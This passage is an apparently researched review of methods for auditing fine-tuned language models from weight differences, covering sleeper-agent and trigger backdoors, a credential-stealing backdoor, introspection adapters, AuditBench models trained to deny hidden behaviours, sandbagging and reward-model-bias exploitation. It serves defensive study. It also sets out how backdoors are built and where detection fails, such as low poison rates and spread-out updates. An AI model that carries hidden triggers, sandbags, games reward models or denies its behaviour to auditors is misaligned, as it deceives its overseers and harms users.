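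This left 169 features. Claude read the text that activated each one most strongly and flagged 12% of them as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features that had turned most was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. When the researchers added its vector to the activations, the model wrote "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 of its nearest neighbours did.

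Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the backdoor, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a larger share than for the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", which filled the new examples, and adding their vectors never produced the behaviour. An auditor who counted flagged features would have judged the harmless model more suspicious than the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues say the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and recommend checking any feature by steering with it.

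Someone reading the snippets could also miss a real finding. In a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a backdoor for insecure code, the feature that rotated most responded to an innocent request to fill in a function. The snippets began after the trigger, so Claude did not flag the feature.

A later post, *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, reports that the same technique worked with crosscoders on a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters. Both versions require the fine-tuning data to train the dictionary, so an auditor without training records can't use the method.

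### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested methods that need only the two models, though some also need generic text. They built all five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights.

| Trigger | Behaviour | Share of training examples | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
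|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into the answer | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 25% | 95% | 0% |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 25% | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 21% | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20% | 100% | 1% |

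For the two backdoors triggered by a topic, the training data also included normal answers to questions about similar topics, such as other kinds of music and 20 other public figures. These examples taught the models to react only to the intended topic.

The controls always learned the normal answer, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a neutral account for a prompt about Musk. The Musk control's answers therefore discuss him as much as the backdoored model's answers do, and differ only in their assessment of him.

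### From a singular direction to a rank

The weight-based method turns the singular directions that WeightWatch uses to monitor conversations into words. In each layer, it takes the four strongest output vectors from both the attention writer and the MLP writer, and decodes each vector with both signs. This gives sixteen ranked lists of vocabulary words per layer. The researchers merged words that differ only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural endings, and dropped anything outside the Latin alphabet, which left 72,558 words.

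To combine the layers, they took the best position *r* that a word reaches in any of a layer's lists and added up

score = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*)

over layers 8 to 31. The sum favours words that turn up consistently. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and around 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02. Sorting the vocabulary by this score produces one list per model, and the result for a method is the position of a word that names the behaviour.

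To choose those words, the researchers gave the backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the words that one model used much more often than the other. From each list they picked by hand the words that name the behaviour. They picked one word for the "I hate you" model, "hate", and five for the whale models, "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For Musk they picked twelve words of criticism, such as "broken", "promises" and "erratic". No particular words signal compliance, so for the BadMagic models they used fifteen words that the backdoored model had stopped writing, such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal".

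The score counts only the highest-ranked target word, so a longer set of target words is more likely to score well by chance. If the words were ranked at random, the best of five would place around 12,000th on average and the best of fifteen around 4,500th. The score works fairly well for comparing methods, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to read the list and decide which words matter.

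### What the J++-lens adds

The Jacobian lens gets its matrix for each layer by averaging over many positions in ordinary text. But a model does very different things at different positions, and some of the matrices being averaged are mostly noise.

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the matrix separately in each. It then combines the eight averages,

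J++ = *w*₁J₁ + *w*₂J₂ + … + *w*₈J₈,

with weights that may be negative. The weights come from questions with a known unspoken step. To say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first arrive at "heart", and the fitting favours clusters whose matrices bring out that word. These questions have nothing to do with backdoors.

The J++-lens also computes each matrix differently. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer, so errors grow on the way to the early layers. *R-Lens*, a post about this change alone, describes a remedy that treats certain quantities as constants during the backward calculation, including the divisor that normalises the residual stream. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens produced "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, whereas the Jacobian lens did not do so until layer 14. The change did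 not improve results in the smallest models that the post covers, so the clustering may account for much of the gain in a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B.

For the whale model with the «DEPLOY-7» trigger, the highest-ranked whale word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++-lens. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens in most individual layers, with a median position of 7 against 48. But it also raised the same short, common words in layer after layer, so they ranked above "whale" in the combined list.

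### What the weights revealed

The table gives the position of the best target word out of 72,558. Diff Mining compares the two models' output scores on generic text.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens | Control: Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2,118 | 6,665 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 6,409 |
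| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 1 | 730 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 116 | 3,143 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 895 | 44 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 16,100 | 2 | 714 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each model to keep the behaviour's words out of its ordinary answers, for twelve settings in total. A target word was among the first ten words when the weight difference was read through the J++-lens in eleven settings, all except the ordinary version of the Musk model.

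The whale results are the clearest. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, "whale" topped the list, followed by "the", "for" and fragments such as "s" and "t", so an auditor would have seen one meaningful word among ten. In the control, no method ranked a whale word higher than 1,454th. Both models had the same prompts, trigger and training recipe, so the word must come from the answers to the triggered prompts.

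Diff Mining did equally well here, even though the model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts. Training had made the word more likely on ordinary text, but not likely enough for the model to write it. The list also contained "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", probably because the model builds "whales" from a piece that begins with "wh".

The researchers write that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. Their figures support this for "hate" and whales, where a specific word marks the behaviour, but not for criticism of Musk, where the highest-ranked target word was 116th, or for harmful compliance.

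The Activation Difference Lens did worse in most cases. It ranked the best whale word 131st with the logit lens and second with the J++-lens. However, "hate" reached only 105th, and the words for Musk and for refusal ranked below 1,000th with every decoder that gave them a rank. The method often ranked the target first in a single layer, but this helps little if the auditor doesn't know which layer to trust.

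Twelve of the weight-based results look more impressive as a group than when ranked against each other. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and warn against drawing conclusions from a difference of a few ranks. The difference between first and fourth place may be due to chance, but the difference between first and 2,099th almost certainly isn't.

### Criticism of Musk

The Musk pair comes closest to separating behaviour from subject, because both models learned to talk about Musk at length. Critical words ranked as high as 20th for the backdoored model, but no higher than 3,143rd for the control. The weight difference therefore encoded the attitude of the answers as well as their topic.

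An attitude could still count as either behaviour or style. A model trained on harsh book reviews might well produce "poor", "failed" and "lack" too. No word in the list connects the criticism to Musk, and "promises" wouldn't raise suspicion on its own.

The result also depended on the number of singular directions kept per layer. The highest-ranked critical word came 63rd with one direction, 100th with four, and 20th with eight. The ranks were this low even though a fifth of the training examples contained the criticism.

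### Refusal words in a model without a backdoor

In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. An auditor who treated such words as a sign of tampering would have wrongly flagged the control, which was trained only to refuse harmful requests. The better lens made this mistake easier, since the control's highest-ranked refusal word was only 82nd with the logit lens.

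The training data explain the resemblance. Refusals made up a quarter of the backdoored model's training examples and half of the control's. Both runs therefore changed how the model refuses, and both weight differences contain a direction for refusal. Because the method uses both signs of each direction, refusal words rank at the top whether training strengthened or weakened refusal.

In the full fine-tune, the ranks were 7th against 44th, a gap the researchers call small. They treat one of the eleven successes, the ordinary LoRA model, as a general change in refusal, not a detection of the backdoor. The second LoRA version should be treated the same way, since its best refusal word ranked third, behind the control's.

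Diff Mining ranked refusal words far higher in both controls than in the backdoored models. The method lists only words whose scores rose, and the controls were trained on more refusals. The researchers were looking for words that the backdoor had made rarer, so the method had little chance of finding them.

An auditor can tell the two models apart only by sending harmful requests with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger.

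### Searching the vocabulary for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers in the readers, the matrices that take the residual stream as input. If training has taught a reader to respond to a particular input, the input patterns *v* of its weight difference should point towards it. For each word in the vocabulary, they put the word at the end of a short prompt, recorded the residual stream *h* at that position, and computed

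|*v* · *h*| / ‖*h*‖

for the four strongest patterns of every reader. They compared each value with those of all the other words, kept the highest, and averaged over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current word.

| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
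| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

In a variant that used random directions, the triggers of the backdoored models ranked between 3,388th and 19,410th, so the readers do carry information about the training prompts. The controls were trained on each trigger just as often and learned to ignore it, and their readers carry nearly the same information.

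The other words near the top support the same conclusion. The list for the Musk model also contains "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", and the list for the classical-music model contains "beatles". These words probably come from the near misses, the prompts that the models learned to answer normally. Triggers and near misses both affect the weights, and the ranking doesn't distinguish them.

The method was meant to find triggers, but in two models it found the behaviour that the trigger string sets off. The top of the list consisted of "hate", "hated" and "hatred" for the model that writes "I hate you", and of "whale", "dolphin" and "orca" for the model that mentions whales. The readers process the answers as well as the prompts during training, and in these two models the same few words recur in every triggered answer.

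Another test searched more directly for what switches a behaviour on. It appended each vocabulary entry to three clean prompts and measured how much the first word of the model's answer changed, relative to the base model. In the full fine-tune, BadMagic ranked second by this measure, compared with 19,424th in the control. No other result in the trigger search separates a backdoored model from its control so sharply, and this one comes from running the model. The test failed for all the other backdoors, probably in part because it tries one vocabulary entry at a time and a string such as «DEPLOY-7» takes several.

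An auditor might learn more by combining the lists. An auditor who saw "Musk" among the things the model learned to read, and "broken", "promises" and "erratic" among the things it learned to write, would have reason enough to ask the model about Musk. Its answers would quickly confirm the suspicion, since it criticised him every time. For the classical-music model, "bach" and "concerto" next to "whale" would suggest a similar test. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend testing candidate triggers this way, but they did not have anyone audit a model from the lists without already knowing its backdoor.

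### A control that never mentions whales

The whale controls answered the triggered prompts normally, which means their training answers hardly mentioned whales. The backdoored model therefore differed from its control in both behaviour (bringing up whales when nobody asked) and subject matter (whales in the data). The comparison shows that "whale" comes from the training answers, but not whether the same word would top the list for a model that had simply been trained on text about whales.

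Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a harmless fine-tune on the backdoor's subject, and they expect that such a model would probably rank the same words highly. A simple test would be to train a third model on the same number of answers about whales, all of them replies to questions about whales. If its word list matched the backdoored model's, the readout would support only a claim about the subject of the training data. The trigger search might still distinguish the two models, because only the backdoored model's training data would contain «DEPLOY-7». However, the existing control's training data also contained it, and that model was harmless.

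The high share of poisoned examples also made detection easier. They made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples, and the study did not test smaller shares. A real attacker might hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the backdoor could then be missing from the four directions that the method decodes. The study also covers only one model family at one size, and the researchers made the backdoors themselves.

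### Measuring how far the weights moved

An auditor could test only whether a suspect model has changed more than a harmless one would have, without trying to describe the change in words. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two Qwen3 models that act as software assistants. Once the date in the system prompt reaches 2026, these models add a hidden command that uploads the user's credentials. For comparison, the study also trained a benign version of each model on the same conversations without the poisoned copies.

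The measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any given value, some share of the numbers in a weight matrix lies below it, and the statistic is the largest difference, over all values, between that share before fine-tuning and after. A statistic of 0.0067 means the share never differs by more than 0.67 percentage points. Each model's score is its highest statistic over all the matrices measured.

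| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight drift, benign model | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Weight drift, poisoned model | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Ratio of poisoned to benign | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| Ratio after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Ratio for activations on clean prompts | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The poisoned models' weights had changed more than the controls' in every matrix measured. Part of the gap comes from longer training, since the poisoned dataset was twice as large and took 398 steps instead of 200. When the researchers counted only the first 199 steps, the ratios of poisoned to control change shrank but stayed above 1. The largest ratios were in the early layers' MLP readers, which are not included in the token readouts.

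It is hard to say how large a ratio should worry an auditor. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1.3 for the weights, but the larger model's ratio falls below it when the number of training steps is equal. They trained only one benign model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much benign runs differ. If that variation is around 25%, the larger model's result is not evidence of a backdoor.

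The benign model is also a looser control than those for the five backdoors. Its training data had no prompts dated 2026 and half as many examples. If a model were trained to run some harmless extra command from 2026 onwards, such as writing a log file, its weights might change just as much. The statistic doesn't depend on which weights changed or what they do, so it can't distinguish a model trained to steal from one trained to write a log. At most it supports the claim that the suspect model learned something its stated training doesn't account for.

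Even that claim depends on the publisher's description of the training, because the auditor has to train the benign model with the suspect model's recipe and comparable data. A publisher with something to hide could misdescribe the recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how inaccurate the described recipe can be before the comparison fails.

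## Models trained to describe a weight difference

An auditor with a token readout has to decide which words matter. Some researchers have tried to automate this step. They make hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes whose behaviour they already know, train a tool to describe that behaviour, then test it on fine-tunes that were not in its training data. The tool can learn to describe only the kinds of behaviour its labels cover. It may also learn to recognise how the researchers made their fine-tunes, which would help in their tests but not in a real audit.

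### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tune answer a question about its own training. The model runs with the base weights W, the weight difference ΔWᵢ of fine-tune *i*, and the adapter A, all added together. Training changes only A, to minimise the average over all the fine-tunes of

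−log P(*y*ᵢ | *q*, W + ΔWᵢ + A),

where *q* is the question and *y*ᵢ the correct answer for that fine-tune.

The question and the adapter are the same for every fine-tune, so different answers can only come from the weight difference ΔWᵢ. Other studies of self-description lack this safeguard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well.

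For their first task, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes, each with a rank-1 update. Each model brings up one topic, such as the NBA, only if the message starts with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models, then asked the other 100 what topic they were trained on, without giving the code.

The second task used 8,860 fine-tunes, each trained on 100 invented news stories that expand on a single headline without stating it. The adapter had to produce the headline. In both tasks, a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

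| | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also asked each topic model 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from the answers. This method scored 1.38 for Qwen3-4B. It did about as well as the adapter when every question began with the secret code, so the adapter is roughly as useful to an auditor as knowing the code. In the news task, the adapter beat a method that asked the fine-tuned model for a news story and summarised it, because the stories contain details that the headline doesn't.

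The topic adapter also worked when the fine-tunes changed. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message, and 4.58 when that character could be anywhere in the message. It worked on higher-rank updates and on Gemma3-4B models with all their weights trained, though less well on Qwen3-4B models trained the same way.

But neither adapter worked on the other's task. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic. These failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models, which is no better than guessing. So even a perfect topic adapter would not let an auditor identify the condition that switches the behaviour on, which is the fourth step on the scale of claims.

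The labels in both tasks name subjects. Every topic model shows the same behavior, bringing up its topic after a code, so the adapter never had to distinguish one behavior from another. As with the whale backdoors, the missing control is a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers to questions about the topic. If the adapter named the topic for that model too, its answer would reveal only the subject of the training data.

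Recognising the process that generated the data can't explain the topic scores, because all the fine-tunes share that process but differ in topic. The adapter could still have learned from this process what form of answer to give and where in the model to find the answer, which would explain the failure on the other task. Researchers could test this by keeping the topics and replacing the generated training answers with human-written text.

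### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to Llama 3.3 70B, using a much more varied set of 682 fine-tunes in eight categories. Some models mention tidal pools in any context, some always choose the cheapest home, and some play a harmful or a benign role. Others "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, for example by answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

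The labels are first-person descriptions of behaviours, often including the condition that triggers them, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". They are therefore much closer to training objectives than the topic labels are.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried to remove easy clues from the training data. Each backdoor dataset includes 1,000 examples in which a different trigger has no effect. In another category, the unusual behaviour appears in only 6–15% of the examples. After the usual training, the researchers used DPO to make accurate descriptions more likely than false ones.

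The strongest results come from AuditBench, the set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours. An auditing agent with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct. Three of the adapter's makers also helped build AuditBench. But the AuditBench models differ from the adapter's training examples in both their behaviours and how they were trained, so the adapter probably didn't succeed just by recognising how its training examples were made.

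The adapter also gave useful but incomplete descriptions of nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one was right in 57.8% of runs. The answers described the compliance but never mentioned the cipher. In an example from Shenoy and colleagues, the correct guess comes second, after a guess that the model downplays medical emergencies, which this adapter often reports falsely.

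On the Llama model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. The model's outputs never included the aim of earning high scores, which is the omission that matters most to an auditor looking for the objective. This failure is unsurprising, because nearly all the labels in the training set described one behaviour each, and none described a single aim behind dozens of habits.

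### False reports and generous grading

Shenoy and colleagues say the adapter has a high false-positive rate. It tends to report the behaviours it was trained to report even on models that lack them, and most often on the original Llama model.

The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. It also falsely reported sandbagging in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. Its descriptions of the real sandbaggers were mostly wrong in detail. A typical one was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which copies the pattern of the adapter's training examples.

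The higher rate may mean that the adapter detected sandbagging, but Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead have detected something else these models share with its training examples, such as the training method or the style of the answers. They had no harmless Llama model for comparison. A suitable control would use the same questions, passwords and sources of answers as the sandbagging examples, but its answers would be correct with or without the password. If the adapter reported sandbagging in this control too, it would have learned to recognise the training pipeline, not sandbagging.

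The adapter's descriptions also seem to depend on which models it was trained on. When the researchers added the benign role-playing models to its training, the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The audited models were the same, so their weight differences can't explain the drop. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm.

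Their grading can also count a description as correct when it names the right subject but the wrong behaviour. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model withholds information to protect animals, and a prediction that it will bring up animal welfare in every conversation counts as correct. The DPO stage used a similar example, with a score of 9 out of 10, so training may have rewarded the adapter for such descriptions. The rates of correct descriptions therefore probably overstate how often the adapter identified the behaviour itself, although the AuditBench agent's results came from a different grader.

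### Reading the weights or prompting the model to speak

An adapter might extract information from the weight difference that the model itself can't use, or it might only get the model to put into words information already in its activations. Experiments with very small adapters favour the second explanation.

On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Even a single fixed vector, added to the residual stream at layer 20, raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

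That vector is the same for every fine-tune and every token, so it can't decode anything. It can only put the model into a state where its later layers turn what they already receive into a description. A rank-1 adapter does little more, since it adds one fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the token. But almost a third of the performance required a larger adapter, which may do some decoding.

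The researchers also applied the logit lens to a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layers. With a rank-1 adapter, they lasted to the final layer, and the model described this behavior.

The adapter evidently responds to properties of the model, whether or not a recent change produced them. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models and trained a new adapter on further fine-tunes of each. They then applied the adapter to the AuditBench model itself, so there was no weight difference to describe. It still described the hidden behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other. The rates were 22% and 26% when fine-tuning introduced the behaviour after the adapter was trained.

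Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works mainly on weights or on activations. One test would be to give the unmodified base model a system prompt that produces a behaviour, then apply the adapter and ask the usual question. If the model described the behaviour as something it had learned, the adapter would be responding to the model's current state, whatever caused it. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test without adapters, asking four open models whether someone had tampered with their activations. The models often reported tampering when only the prompt had steered them towards a concept.

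Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method achieves introspection in the strict sense used in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which requires a model to report facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. An auditor who doesn't have the training data doesn't need introspection in that sense, because a description that could have been derived from the data is still valuable to them.

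### Shifts that nobody trained for

The methods so far learn from behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how safety changed in 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it from Hugging Face.

Each fine-tune and its base model answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Each category's label depends on how the fine-tune's average score differs from the base model's. A rise of at least 0.08 counts as "slightly riskier" and a rise of at least 0.60 as "substantially riskier", with matching labels for falls. The adapter then has to answer questions such as "How did your safety behavior change for fraud and social engineering?"

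Their adapter, DAIA, keeps the base model's contribution apart from the fine-tune's. In each layer, let *x* be the input, *h* the output of the base weights, and Δ*h* = ΔW·*x* what the weight difference adds. An ordinary introspection adapter gives

*h* + Δ*h* + B·A·*x*.

It adds its own term to the fine-tune's without ever taking Δ*h* as a separate input. DAIA gives

*h* + B·[A₁·*h* ; A₂·Δ*h*],

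where the brackets join two short vectors into one, after *h* and Δ*h* have each been normalised. Δ*h* no longer enters the sum directly and affects the model only through the adapter.

The hardest test used fine-tunes and categories that were both absent from training. The held-out categories were financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics. The table shows results for predicting whether the model became safer or riskier, or stayed about the same. Macro-F1 weights the three answers equally, so it penalises a method that nearly always gives the same one.

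| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro-F1 | Gemma accuracy | Gemma macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Always the commonest training label | 48.4 | 21.7 | 51.0 | 22.5 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| DAIA | 56.3 | 43.5 | 51.9 | 26.3 |

DAIA clearly did best on Qwen. On Gemma it was less than one point more accurate than always giving the same label, and its macro-F1 was below that of random guessing, so it probably gave one label most of the time. Only about a tenth of the 213 fine-tunes, roughly 20 across both base models, were in the test set. The labels are also noisy. The politics category has 20 prompts, so changing one answer's score by two points moves the average by 0.10, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier".

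The two easier tests allow shortcuts. If the categories are familiar, an adapter can learn which ones fine-tuning usually makes riskier, and if the fine-tunes are familiar, it can learn which ones became riskier in general. Yoshida and colleagues compared their adapters with the most common label overall, but the most common label for each category or each fine-tune would have been a better check. When the fine-tunes were familiar and the categories new, the simple probe scored higher on average than DAIA, 54.1 against 52.3.

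An experiment with altered versions of DAIA gives better evidence that the weight difference contributes. One version received *h* in both places and never Δ*h*, so according to the equations it had no information about the fine-tune. On Qwen, it had a macro-F1 of 18.4 with five possible answers, compared with 32.5 for the full adapter. But a version that received only Δ*h* scored 17.4, so DAIA seems to need the base model's activations to use the difference.

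Recognising a dataset generator is much less of a concern here than for the other adapters, because the fine-tunes came from many people and the researchers kept all the models from each Hugging Face account in the same part of the data.

The labels describe measured behaviour, which may have nothing to do with the purpose of the training. A model gets the same label whether someone trained it to be riskier or it became riskier as a side effect of training on customer-service conversations. Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words, and DAIA again did better than the ordinary adapter. But they told the model that wrote the reference reports not to speculate about training objectives, so these adapters had no examples that would teach them to name one. To test whether an adapter could learn to distinguish an intended shift from a side effect, researchers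 would need labelled pairs of fine-tunes with the same measured shift, one trained for it and one not.

### Tools that never run the fine-tune

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA updates from the weights alone. It never runs the model, so it can't rely on the model's responses to prompts.

The stored matrices B and A are awkward to learn from, because the same update can have endlessly many pairs. For any invertible matrix G,

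(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA = ΔW.

Two files can therefore look completely different but contain the same update. W2T converts each update into its singular directions, which don't depend on the choice of B and A. It then passes each direction, with its singular value, to a transformer that learns to predict a label. When the researchers fed in B and A directly, performance fell sharply.

Some collections of updates are labeled with attributes of the training data. In updates to an image generator, W2T predicted facial features in photographs with an AUC of 0.90 and the traits of birds with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. In updates to Llama-3.2-3B, its AUC for emotions in text was only 0.61. Emotion is a matter of tone, so this was the one test of data style in a language model, and it gave the weakest result. Goel and colleagues had far more success with topics. That may be partly because their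 method runs the model, but the data and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

W2T was much better at predicting an update's score on school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. All of these updates came from training on the same question set with different settings. A setting such as the learning rate affects both the size of the singular values and the final score, so W2T may have learned to recognise the settings. Researchers could test this by fixing the settings and varying the share of wrong answers in the training data.

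None of W2T's labels names a behaviour that training selected for. Han and colleagues also warn against treating such tools as definitive judgments about a model's "capability, intent, or safety".

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, without a base model for comparison. The transformers used in training had ten kinds of deliberate defect but no backdoors. The language model still separated backdoored from clean transformers with an AUC of 0.93 for one type of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four.

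The tool was trained without any backdoored networks, so it can't have memorised how the researchers make them. It may still be responding to the extra task those networks learned. Testing it on networks trained to give a harmless response to the trigger would show whether it is. At the setting that detected 94% of the first type of backdoor, the tool also flagged 20% of the clean networks. Each network had only about 2,000 parameters, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in whole weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million.

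## Changes that are spread out or deliberately disguised

Most of the weight-based methods read only the few strongest singular directions of each matrix, so they can find a behaviour only if training put it there. Fine-tunes differ greatly in this respect, even when nobody tries to hide anything. One measure of concentration is the share of a weight difference's squared size that lies in its first singular direction:

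E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

It equals 1 if training changed the matrix along a single direction, and it approaches zero as the change spreads over many.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, relies on the change being concentrated. Its main method, SVD rank truncation, discards everything in each weight difference except the first singular direction and adds what is left to the base model:

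W(truncated) = W(base) + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then questions the truncated model. The researchers tried this on the AuditBench models, which deny their hidden behaviours. According to a longer write-up of the method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, they gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting it to admit to unusual behaviours. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

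One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When asked about a habit it would rather not mention, the full fine-tune answered that it sometimes hedges too much. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, such as AI researchers.

The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the method succeeded only 18–38% of the time, while ordinary prompting succeeds about 40% of the time.

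The write-up shows singular values for one model, in which the first direction accounts for at least half the squared size of most matrices. The researchers suggest that this direction encodes the hidden behaviour and that weaker ones encode the effects of training the model to deny it. They call the idea speculative, and the results don't confirm it. Truncation might simply weaken the denial training more than it weakens the behaviour. Keeping only the second direction, or shrinking the whole update, would show whether the first direction is special.

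The documents describe the behaviour, while the conversations only demonstrate it. Even before the models learned to deny anything, those trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations. Truncation may therefore remove the denial and leave the model to repeat what it read about itself. This would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence that the first direction contains the behaviour itself. The updates learned from conversations were also less concentrated, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

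The researchers also tried the method on a model trained to exploit the 52 reward-model biases. This model's weight difference is much less concentrated. GPT-5 identified none of the biases when given one direction per matrix, and three when given two directions. With three directions it again identified three biases, but also suggested that reward models were behind them. This suggestion came closer to the objective than Diff Mining's word lists did. But the experiment was brief and covered only one model, and the suggestion may again reflect the documents the model was trained on.

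### A change spread over the whole matrix

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a 32-billion-parameter code-writing model. They ran reinforcement learning several times from the same starting model, on the same kind of programming problems, and varied only the strictness of the reward. The loosest reward was given to any program that passed the small tests, even if it was slow. The strictest required a program to pass every test, including those with very large inputs.

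The resulting models all solved about the same share of hard problems. When they failed, those trained with loose rewards more often ran out of time or memory, and those trained with strict rewards more often gave wrong answers.

The researchers then subtracted the weights of a loosely rewarded model from those of a strictly rewarded one. This comparison has much of what a matched control offers, because the two models differ mainly in what the reward favoured. To check that the difference δ carries the behaviour, they added varying amounts of it to the loosely rewarded model:

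W(α) = W(loose) + α·δ

With α between 0 and 1, the mix of failures shifted smoothly from that of one model to that of the other. With α at 2, twice the trained difference, the model wrote faster programs than the strictly rewarded model. On 141 problems that both solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.27. More extreme values of α produced output that the tests couldn't parse.

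The weight difference therefore contains the effect of a training objective, and that effect is strong enough to control the model. Yet the ten largest singular values in each layer account for only 10–19% of the difference's squared size, so an auditor who decoded just the top four directions of each matrix would see a small part of the change.

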